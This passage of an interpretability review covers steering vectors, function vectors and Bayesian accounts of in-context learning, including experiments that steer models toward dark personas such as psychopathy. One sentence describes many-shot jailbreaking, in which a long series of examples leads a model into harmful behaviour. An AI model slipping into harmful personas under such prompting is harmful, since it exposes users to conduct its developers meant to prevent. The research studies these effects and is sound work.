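$$\log\frac{p(c\mid v)}{p(c'\mid v)} = w\cdot v + b_0$$

Suppose also that the readout w points along the concept's own direction d, so that w = kd. Adding m copies of d to the state then gives

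$$w\cdot(v + m\,d) + b_0 = (w\cdot v + b_0) + m\,k\,\|d\|^2$$

The last term is $am$, with $a = k\|d\|^2$. It doesn't depend on $v$, so the shift is the same for every prompt. The log prior odds are also the same for every prompt, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior.

The derivation treats the readout's result as the model's belief, but later layers may not use the direction that the readout measures. Testing the equation therefore requires changing the model's state and measuring its output.

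### The crossover point

The target concept becomes more likely than its complement when the log-odds reach zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover comes at 3² = 9 demonstrations without steering. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers the crossover to 2² = 4 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Posterior | Log-odds with steering | Posterior with steering |
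|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.88 |

The vector always adds 1 to the log-odds, but it raises the posterior by 0.07 with no demonstrations and by 0.23 with four. A vector that seems too weak to matter in a short prompt can therefore change the answer in a longer one. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting such sudden changes could help with many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples leads a model into harmful behaviour.

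### Experiments with personas and flipped labels

Bigelow and colleagues used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model can't adopt the persona by repeating one word.

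They tested the instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and steered each one at the layer where steering worked best. For every persona, they combined 29 steering strengths with 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations. For each combination, they measured the probability of the answer that fits the persona and averaged it over 100 random prompts. They fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages. They tested the equation by leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the missing values.

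| Model | Correlation for behaviour | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for behaviour was also 0.98 in Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a persona. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

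In a further experiment, closer to the word tasks used to study function vectors, the model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the three labels swapped. The steering vector was the difference between the mean states for swapped and normal labels. Learning the new labels took many more demonstrations than adopting a persona, but the equation's predictions still had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour.

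These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths used in the fit, and any smooth response is nearly linear when the strength is small. One value of a works for every prompt length, which is more informative because the vector's effect on the log-odds would grow with N if it made each demonstration count for more. Fitting an equation that lets steering change γ as well would test this directly.

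Averaging also hides what happens in individual prompts. If each prompt switched abruptly from one persona to the other, but at a different number of demonstrations, the average would still rise smoothly. The fits therefore can't show whether a single prompt produces a graded belief. Bigelow and colleagues note that the equation fits averages better than it fits the raw data.

### A prior or just a shift

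Even perfect additivity wouldn't show that the vector changes a prior. Bayes' rule adds the log prior odds to the evidence, so a constant shift could equally come from extra evidence, such as an instruction at the start of every prompt to adopt the persona. The equation also assumes that the probability of the answer equals the posterior on the concept, so the shift could instead come from a change in how the model answers given a persona.

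Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive similar curves without any Bayesian inference over concepts. In their simplified model, every context has its own vector, and a matrix W converts it directly into scores for the next token. These scores are log-probabilities up to a constant. Let the steering vector be the mean vector of contexts that express a concept minus the mean of those that don't. Let M(z) be the corresponding difference in the average log-probability of token z. For any two tokens z and z′, steering with strength m then gives

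$$\log\frac{p_m(z)}{p_m(z')} = \log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_0(z')} + m\,\big[M(z)-M(z')\big]$$

The log-odds are linear in m simply because of how the model converts scores into probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as m increases. They also found mostly S-shaped curves in eleven real language models, except in some cases where steering made the model produce punctuation.

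If we steer a real model at a middle layer, the later layers could bend this straight line or make its slope depend on the prompt, so a constant slope is still informative about the model. But a sigmoidal response to steering isn't by itself evidence of Bayesian inference.

### Where steering breaks down

The equation holds only for moderate strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the expected curve appeared at strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. Past a threshold that varied by persona, the average probability of the matching answer moved towards 0.5, even after many demonstrations.

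Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide a likely explanation. They prove that adding a very large vector at every position makes the output stop depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so the added vector makes up nearly all of what remains. A model that gives the same answer to every question would match the persona half the time, since "Yes" fits half of the statements.

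Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, steered the same Gemma and Qwen models at the same layers. They compared the log-probabilities of answers for and against a concept, and found that the difference was linear in m at first, then bent and levelled off. They modelled it as

$$(\alpha_p\,m + \beta)\,D(m) + b$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the effect of the vector, β is the contribution of the original state, and D(m) falls as steering moves the state away from the activations the model normally produces. D multiplies β as well as the steering term, so strong steering also weakens the influence of the prompt. The formula usually explained more than 95 per cent of the variation, although it has nine adjustable constants.

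Xu and colleagues also measured how much probability the models gave to valid answers of either kind. This probability was highest near zero steering and fell as steering got stronger in either direction. A change of prior over personas shouldn't make a model less able to give a relevant answer, so strong steering must do something else as well.

Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in phi-4-mini. They suggest that the model might represent beliefs nonlinearly, that it might not represent the concept, or that their method might have failed to find the right vector. Their equation also considers only a target and its complement, but a model choosing among many tasks would need log-odds for each.

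### Steering vectors and function vectors

Bigelow and colleagues used contrastive steering vectors. They took the mean state at the end of questions answered as the persona would answer them, and subtracted the mean state for the opposite answers. Function vectors involve no such subtraction and come only from selected attention heads, so the experiments don't show that function vectors change a prior.

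The argument for additivity does carry over, because it applies to any vector with a component along the direction that later layers read. Todd and colleagues' results for GPT-J allow a rough check of additivity. Their function vector raised accuracy by 3.1 in log-odds without demonstrations and by 2.7 in prompts with shuffled outputs, although accuracy started much higher in the second case. But accuracy measures how often the right answer comes first, not its probability, so a proper test would be to add a function vector at several strengths to prompts with different numbers of demonstrations.

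One result suggests that such a test might fail. Bigelow and colleagues also computed psychopathy vectors from prompts with up to 128 demonstrations, which makes them more like function vectors. These vectors were longer than the one computed without demonstrations, and their direction changed sharply after the first demonstration. When scaled to the length of the original vector, they steered the model less than it did. Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for this. If demonstrations and steering moved the state along the same line, the vectors' direction should have stayed the same.

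### Linear in probability or linear in log-odds

Yan and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues both describe activations as linear in the model's belief, but on different scales. The state's position is linear in the probability of a task in the posterior-weighted mixtures, but linear in the log-odds in the derivation of the steering equation. The two-task example shows the difference. The last two columns use units that make the positions agree up to two demonstrations.

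| Demonstrations | Posterior on antonym | Log-odds | Position if linear in probability | Position if linear in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 2.77 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 4.16 | 0.97 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 5.55 | 0.99 | 2.40 |

Measurements at posteriors between 0.2 and 0.8 can hardly distinguish a state that is linear in probability from one that is linear in log-odds. Near certainty, another piece of equally strong evidence barely changes the first but shifts the second by the same amount as before.

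Evidence against a well-supported task would be an even clearer test. After ten demonstrations of the antonym task, a demonstration that favours association by 4 to 1 lowers the log-odds of the antonym task by 1.39 but its probability by only about 0.00001. The model's state would therefore move back one whole step if it is linear in log-odds, and would barely move if it is linear in probability.

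Steering can also distinguish the claims. If the state tracks log-odds, adding a given vector changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever the state starts. If it tracks probability, a vector that raises the probability by 0.1 adds 0.41 to the log-odds when the posterior is 0.5, and 0.81 when it is 0.8. Bigelow and colleagues found a constant effect on the log-odds, which favours the log-odds claim. This evidence is indirect because they measured the model's answers, not how far the state moved along the steering direction as demonstrations accumulated.

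Both claims could also be true, but in different layers. The construction in Yan and colleagues' theorem starts with a state that is linear in probability and later takes logarithms. The measurement should therefore cover every layer, in a setting where the researchers know the exact posterior.

Two studies come close to this. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave pretrained models long sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the probabilities of the hidden states from the residual stream better than they recovered shuffled or random ones. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steered a teacher model among eight hidden states as it wrote. A linear map could then recover a noisy version of an ideal observer's posterior over those states from a student model's activations. Both studies fitted probabilities,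 but because log-odds rise with probability, good fits don't rule out the log-odds scale. Fitting both to the same activations and comparing the errors where the posterior is near 0 or 1 would be more informative.

A state may also use neither scale. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* examines 45 models, each with only 4,051 parameters, that process groups of three letters. One letter represents a cause and the other two its effects. In one setting, each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, so one effect shifts the log-odds on the cause by 1.39 and two that agree shift it by 2.77. An ideal learner has to distinguish one effect from two. In the trained models, the belief direction in the residual stream encoded which way the evidence pointed, but not the number of effects. The final normalisation step incorporated that number and produced an approximate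 posterior. A probe of the belief direction alone would miss this part of the model's calculation.

### Changing beliefs in a story

In the persona experiments, every demonstration supports the same persona. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used short stories, where later evidence can contradict earlier evidence. After each sentence, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds some trapped creatures and rescues them. The happiness rating dropped after the accident and recovered by the end.

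The researchers also trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's state at layer 9 while it read the story without the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres, and 0.11 for a set of unrelated concepts. The state therefore tracks the ratings when they fall as well as when they rise, which a signal that only accumulates couldn't do.

This doesn't settle which scale the state uses. A rating of 5 might mean that the story is moderately happy or that the model is unsure whether the story is happy, and only in the second case does the rating express a degree of belief. The raw predictions were also systematically wrong, and the researchers corrected them with isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve. The relation between state and rating may therefore not be quite linear, but this doesn't show that it is logarithmic.

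Steering with a vector for one concept often changed the ratings for other concepts too. A vector for sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. For emotions, these side effects correlated at 0.65 with how close the concepts were on a map built from the model's ratings. This conflicts with the assumption that concept directions are nearly orthogonal, at least for related concepts. A vector for one persona might similarly change the model's belief in several others, which an equation with only two concepts can't represent.

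The derivation of the steering equation also assumes that the direction that best reads a concept is the one that changes it. In the story experiments, adding the probe's direction at a single layer had almost no effect on the ratings, because later layers cancelled the change. Adding it across seven layers did change the ratings. Adding the difference between mean states changed them even at a single layer, but its largest effect was smaller than that of the probe directions.

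## Does one task give one vector?

Most of the vectors described so far came from lists of demonstrations. If such a vector is the model's θ for "antonym", the model should form the same vector when the task is presented as a multiple-choice quiz, in another language or as an instruction. Todd and colleagues showed that a function vector still works in new templates and in ordinary sentences. Later studies also varied the prompts used to extract the vector.

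### Antonyms as a list and as a quiz

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson compared seven relations, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, translation, categories ("apple → fruit"), causes and effects ("rain → wet"), past tenses and plurals. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats, or 1,050 prompts in total. Open-ended English prompts contained five word pairs and a query, and open-ended French prompts had the same structure. Multiple-choice prompts contained three solved questions, each with four lettered options, and then a new question. The researchers tested the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

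They scored the attention heads by activation patching, as Todd and colleagues had done, but averaged the scores over all three formats. They then summed the top heads' outputs for each prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for one relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same kind of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they came from seven different relations. Format therefore affected a vector's direction far more than the relation did. The vectors still grouped by format when the correct response to a multiple-choice question was the word itself rather than its letter, so the lettered answers don't explain the difference.

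Low cosines can be misleading, however. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part f, which is the same for all relations, and a relation part t, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine between two different relations in the same format is then

$$\frac{\|f\|^2}{\|f\|^2+\|t\|^2}$$

If this is 0.90, the relation part makes up only 10 per cent of the vector's squared length. Now compare the same relation in two formats. Even if t is identical in both, the cosine is only

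$$\frac{\|t\|^2}{\|f\|^2+\|t\|^2} = 0.10$$

Two vectors can therefore be nearly orthogonal and still contain exactly the same information about the relation.

Opiełka and colleagues looked for a shared part in the outputs of the three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that ranked in the top ten for every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, these outputs grouped by relation, but those for the same relation were again nearly orthogonal across formats. The researchers conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". But a small shared part would be hard to see in this comparison too. A better test would subtract each format's average vector before comparing the outputs.

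Their patching results suggest that prompts in different formats share something. They took the mean outputs of attention heads on working prompts in one format and inserted them into broken prompts in another. The table gives the largest average rise in the probability of the correct answer from patching a single head of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Source of the output | Prompt that received it | Largest effect |
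|---|---|---|
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 |
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 |
| Multiple-choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple-choice | 0.02 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple-choice | 0.01 |

An output from a quiz can help the model complete a list, so the later layers can use it despite the low cosine similarity. An output from a list hardly helps the model answer a quiz, perhaps because answering a quiz also requires comparing the options.

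### Choosing heads for stability

Activation patching selects heads by their effect on the answer. Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads by their stability, using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience.

1. Record a head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second table with a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair, whatever the formats.
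4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables.

A head scores highly if its outputs for antonyms are similar in lists and quizzes but differ from its outputs for plurals. The "concept vector" is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In all four models, concept vectors reflected the relation more and the format less than function vectors did. They still contained some information about format, since vectors from the same question format had a mean cosine of 0.55.

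The two methods mostly pick different heads. The two top-five lists shared no heads in any model. The top-20 lists shared none in Llama 3.1 70B, one each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and four in Qwen 2.5 7B. The separation is weaker further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas chance would give about ten.

A high similarity score shows that a head's output varies with the relation, but not that the model uses that output. None of the top five concept-vector heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked among the top five in any of the cross-format patching experiments.

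### Steering an ambiguous prompt

Opiełka and colleagues compared the effects of the two kinds of vector using prompts with three pairs for one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two English–French translations and an English query. Without steering, the models tended to translate the query. The researchers then added a vector for the earlier relation, multiplied by 10 or 15.

For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49 per cent probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most with an antonym vector, in percentage points.

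| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", both French for "sweet", so the French function vector made the model give an antonym in French. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model start a quiz-style answer.

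In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, so the language signal isn't specific to French. Concept vectors barely raised it. When the antonym pairs were in Spanish and the competing task was translation into English, a concept vector from English prompts made the model favour the Spanish antonym. It seems that the concept vector strengthens the antonym relation and the prompt determines the language.

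Concept vectors are more stable than function vectors, but their causal effect is weaker. When the format matched, function vectors usually raised the probability of the right answer more. In prompts with no demonstrations, concept vectors did almost nothing. They may therefore amplify a task that the model has already found in the prompt without being able to start one.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation, while the function-vector heads carry it out. In that case, changing what the concept-vector heads detect should change the function vector. They also suggest that the concept-vector heads might instead belong to a backup mechanism that doesn't contribute to ordinary runs. The two groups lie in similar layers, which fits a parallel backup somewhat better than a sequence in which one group feeds the other.

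### Changes of wording

Smaller changes to the prompt reduce accuracy much less. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tested vectors from each template in all the others. With six models, this gave 4,032 combinations of source and destination. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.74 whether or not the templates matched. When the templates differed, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on past tenses and from 0.83 to 0.66 on translation into Spanish. Transfer between different styles, such as a question and a formula, was no worse than transfer within a style.

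The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors hardly predicted whether a vector from one template would work in the other. It explained at most 1.1 per cent of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task already explained. This is another reason not to measure stability by cosine similarity alone.

Nadaf's test is easier than switching from lists to multiple-choice quizzes. None of its templates is multiple-choice, and every one contains a word such as "antonym" or "opposite", so the receiving prompt already names the task. Nadaf also computes each vector as a difference between mean states in the same template, which removes some of the template's own contribution.

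Subtraction has the same effect for other kinds of concepts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) generated stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness. For each pair, they subtracted the mean activations on one set of stories from those on the other. They repeated this with the same stories presented in five ways, for example as plain text or as an assistant's reply. In Qwen3 8B, the vectors for the same pair under different presentations had mean cosines of about 0.92 to 0.97. The text that a presentation adds is the same for both sets of stories, so most of its effect cancels out. If function vectors are the sum of a format part and a relation part, subtracting the average vector for each format should make them more stable across formats too.

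For some tasks, whether a vector works at all depends on the format. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) asked models to identify the part of a sentence that a "not" applies to by copying it out, putting brackets around it or giving its last word. Vectors recovered between 0 and 50 per cent of the answers that the models got right with demonstrations, depending on the model and the format. For finding the negating word itself, they recovered 80 to 90 per cent. With ten demonstrations, Qwen3 4B's own accuracy ranged from 76 per cent for copying to 33 per cent for the last word, so part of the problem may be that the three formats are not one task for the model.

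### Instructions instead of demonstrations

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" specifies a task without any examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended Todd and colleagues' method to such prompts, using 50 tasks and 12 models. A larger model wrote the instructions, and they kept the five that worked best for each task. Finding the important heads also requires prompts that lack the task information. An instruction has no example outputs to shuffle, so the researchers replaced it with random tokens, a piece of Wikipedia text or an instruction for a different task, each of similar length and probability.

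Adding the resulting instruction vectors to prompts with neither instructions nor demonstrations raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. Real instructions still worked much better, giving 85 per cent accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same as ten demonstrations.

Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were the same in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. The overlap is small, but chance would give fewer than one. The next table gives the average effect per head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, measured as the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

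| Heads selected using | Effect in demonstration prompts | Effect in instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Each group of heads works best with the kind of prompt used to select it. The instruction heads have a larger effect with demonstrations than the demonstration heads have with instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the model partly uses heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations when it infers tasks from instructions. The instruction heads also have smaller effects, which suggests that instruction-following is spread over more of the model.

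In most of the models compared, adding both the demonstration vector and the instruction vector worked better than adding either alone. Adding the same vector twice often did about as well, so some of the gain comes from the stronger intervention. The gain alone therefore doesn't show that the two vectors contain different information.

Training can make instruction vectors more effective without merging the two mechanisms. In OLMo 2 7B, instruction vectors worked better after supervised fine-tuning, and better still after preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. In the Llama models, the two kinds of prompt had no more heads in common after instruction tuning than before. Davidson and colleagues point out that their method didn't find a common representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists.

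### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did find one with another method. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they converted each attention head's output into words and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one head in layer 16 produced "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries and capitals that didn't contain the word. When the task was to name the maker of a product, the same head produced "companies".

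The researchers call such heads lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a task if, in at least 10 per cent of the prompts of a given style, its top ten words include at least one from a prepared list. This standard is lenient and depends on which words are listed. On average across 17 tasks, 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The lexical task heads were mostly different from the function-vector heads.

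Lexical task heads also have causal effects. Yang, Li and colleagues recorded the heads' mean outputs for a task, scaled them up and inserted them into prompts with only a query, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs recorded from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, while outputs from a related task had much smaller ones. The heads therefore pass on a similar signal from both kinds of prompt and, unlike concept vectors, can make the model perform a task that the prompt doesn't specify.

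More demonstrations activated more lexical task heads and increased the size of their outputs, and accuracy also rose in 14 of the 17 tasks. The misleading pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which could match a product with either its maker or its country, weakened the heads for "company" and strengthened those for "country". Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may implement the accumulation of evidence that Bigelow and colleagues describe. But they didn't compare the outputs with a calculated posterior, and many other signals would also grow with the number of demonstrations.

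These heads are the best candidate so far for a task state that is both stable and causal. But on some tasks they account for only a tenth of the model's performance, and all 17 tasks have short names. Their output, like a function vector, might be only strong evidence that later layers use to determine the task.

### Vectors in other languages

In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for translating English words into French, German or Spanish, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added each vector while the model processed an English word and measured how high the correct translation in each of ten languages ranked among all possible next tokens. The average rank improved in all ten, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The tokens that gained most for a single word often came from several languages.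 For "password" in Gemma 2 2B, these tokens included the beginnings of its Italian, Spanish and Russian translations.

Vectors for different target languages also rely on similar heads. Six to eight of the ten most important heads, depending on the model, were the same for all three target languages. Removing a vector's direction from the residual stream made correct translations rank lower, including translations into other languages. Accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most one or two percentage points.

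A better rank need not mean a correct answer. As Laiyk and colleagues note, a translation that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still useless. Their result is also evidence against the vector being a copy of θ. Translating into French and translating into German are different tasks, and a model that infers "English to French" should favour the French word. A vector that promotes translations in many languages seems to represent translation in general, and leaves out part of what the demonstrations specify.

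A fairer test of stability keeps the task the same and changes only the language of the prompt. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for emotion detection in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3 8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, and they remained effective in other languages. The high similarities alone don't show that the vectors are similar because they share a task, since Opiełka and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.90 even between vectors for different relations in the same format. Comparing the emotion vectors with vectors for a different task in the same five languages would test this.

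### Relation and format in the latent concept

Whether function vectors fail the stability test depends on what θ includes. If θ is only the relation, such as "antonym", the function vector can't be θ, because it changes with the format. If θ also includes the format, an antonym list and an antonym quiz are different concepts and should produce different vectors.

The broad reading is closer to the original theory. For Xie and colleagues, the latent concept governs the course of a whole document, and in the Stanford post on their work, the concept explicitly includes the document's format. Opiełka and colleagues likewise suggest replacing the single function vector for each relation with one that depends on both relation and format.

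If the narrow reading is right, the model has some other state that represents the relation in every format, and removing that state should make the model worse at antonyms in lists, quizzes and instructions. Concept vectors are stable enough but show little sign of this causal role. Lexical task heads are more promising, but inserting their outputs doesn't show that the heads are necessary.

The broad reading predicts that a vector will contain whatever the format implies about the next tokens, which fits the French antonyms and the opening brackets. It also predicts that prompts calling for the same continuation should produce the same state. The results of Davidson and colleagues are a problem for this second prediction. Their instruction prompts and demonstration prompts both end with a query in the form "Q: big A:" and call for "small", yet they rely on mostly different heads. The broad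 reading could account for this by treating a list of examples and an instruction as different kinds of document. Researchers would then have to decide in advance which features θ includes, because if any difference between prompts can count as a difference in θ, no result could show that a vector is unstable.

A prompt that changes format halfway through could help distinguish the two readings. In the two-task example, three demonstrations raise the posterior on antonym from 0.20 to 0.94. Suppose the prompt then switches to a multiple-choice question. On the narrow reading, the posterior should still be 0.94 when the quiz starts. On the broad reading, it should fall back to 0.20 if antonym lists and antonym quizzes are unrelated concepts. It could also fall somewhere in between, because a document that lists antonyms may well go on to test them, and the prior could reflect this.

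The vectors themselves offer a more precise test. If the model represents relation and format as separate parts and adds them, the difference between two relations should be the same in every format:

$$v_{\text{antonym, quiz}} - v_{\text{plural, quiz}} = v_{\text{antonym, list}} - v_{\text{plural, list}}$$

If this holds approximately, the model has a stable variable for the relation, and the function vector is that variable plus a term for the format. The two readings would then differ mainly in which of these θ refers to. If it fails, the model may have separate states for each combination of relation and format, linked only by their effects on later layers.

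## What can be identified in principle

Vectors for the same task can differ between extraction methods as well as between formats. Uniqueness, the fourth of the five tests, allows such differences only if they don't affect what the model does. Statisticians call this kind of problem identifiability.

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p_\theta$, one for each setting of its parameters θ. In the classical definition, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give it, the parameters are identifiable if

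$$p_\theta = p_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'$$

Identifiability requires that two different settings never predict exactly the same data. The two-task example breaks this condition if an observer sees only how often the model answers "small" to "big", because changing the prior and changing one of the tasks can have the same effect on that number. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between the two changes.

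Neural networks always break the condition, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a weaker definition, in which θ and θ′ only have to be equivalent when they give equal distributions, for example equal up to a linear map.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of internal representations. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches a hidden variable that generated the data. A representation could be statistically but not structurally identifiable if every training run mixed "antonym" with "list format" in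 the same way.

A claim that a vector is the model's θ can therefore fail in several ways. The demonstrations may not determine the task, the model's behaviour may not determine the vector, and the vector may not correspond to a meaningful concept.

### Whether the demonstrations determine the task

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu and colleagues made sure that the demonstrations left only one possible rule. Each item has seven or eight attributes, each of which is low, medium or high, and a hidden rule labels the item HELP or HURT. The rule has three or four conditions, such as "x1 is low or medium". Depending on the form of the rule, an item is labelled HELP if it meets all the conditions, at least one of them, or at least a minimum number m. They generated eight random versions of each form and size, for a total of 48 rules.

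The researchers then listed every rule of the same form that fitted the examples. After 100 examples, only the true rule was left in 47 of the 48 cases, and after 200 examples in all of them. They also proved a general bound. Suppose that a rival disagrees with the true rule on at least a fraction δ of items, averaged over the two labels. It survives n random, balanced examples with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n$, so

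$$P(\text{some rival survives}) \le (\text{number of rivals}) \times (1-\delta)^n$$

With 1,000 rivals and δ = 0.1, there is a 99 per cent chance that only the true rule is left after 110 examples. This noiseless case is similar to Xie and colleagues' result, in which the weight of a rival concept also shrinks exponentially.

Ten or twelve examples, the usual number in function-vector experiments, would not have been enough to identify the rule. For a typical rule that required at least a set number of its four conditions to hold, 660 other rules still fit after 12 examples. For 82 per cent of the test items, however, the examples settled the label before they settled the rule, so a model can predict well from evidence that doesn't determine the task. This check isn't possible for word tasks such as antonyms, because nobody can list all the alternatives that a language model might consider.

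The four models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, wrote rules that included too many attributes, 6.6 to 7.5 on average when at most four mattered. Requiring an exact match of attributes is a strict standard, because an extra attribute in an "all conditions" rule doesn't change the labels if every level of it is allowed. But even when any rule that gave the right labels counted as correct, the models succeeded at most 6 per cent of the time.

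Liu and colleagues then gave the models parts of the answer along with the examples. The table shows how often the stated rule was fully correct, as a range over the four models.

| Hint | All conditions | At least one | At least m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–6% | 0% | 0% |
| Relevant attributes | 19–84% | 0% | 0% |
| Allowed levels | 0–6% | 0–9% | 0% |
| Attributes and levels | 97–100% | 81–100% | 0–100% |
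| Attributes and levels, with one wrong level added to each | 31–97% | 0–38% | 0–16% |

In the first two columns, the attributes and levels together make up the whole rule, so a model can get the high scores in the fourth row by doing little more than copying them. The drop in the last row suggests that the models often copied the hint without checking it against the examples.

Training can close the gap between predicting labels and stating the rule. After fine-tuning on both tasks, Qwen2.5 7B stated 97 per cent of new rules correctly, up from none, and its prediction accuracy rose from 64 to 98 per cent. After fine-tuning only on stating rules, it stated 96 per cent correctly, but its prediction accuracy fell to chance, perhaps partly because it no longer reliably answered with a label. A model that can state the rule therefore doesn't automatically use it to predict.

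### Directions that later layers ignore

Even when the demonstrations determine the task, a successful intervention doesn't determine the vector. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −5) then has the same effect, although the cosine similarity is about 0.2 between the first two vectors and −0.92 between the last two.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this for a real network. Let J(x) be the matrix that gives the change in each output score for a small change in the activations at one layer. Adding a vector v with strength α changes the scores by about

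$$\alpha\,J(x)\,v$$

If $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. The paper's proposition is that, within this linear approximation, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents pointing in other directions.

In a transformer, the equivalence is usually only approximate. J depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on the later layers after "big" may have one after "hot", and $v_0$ must have no effect for any prompt. Such a direction may not exist, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so every direction could affect some token slightly. The error also grows with steering strength, as α².

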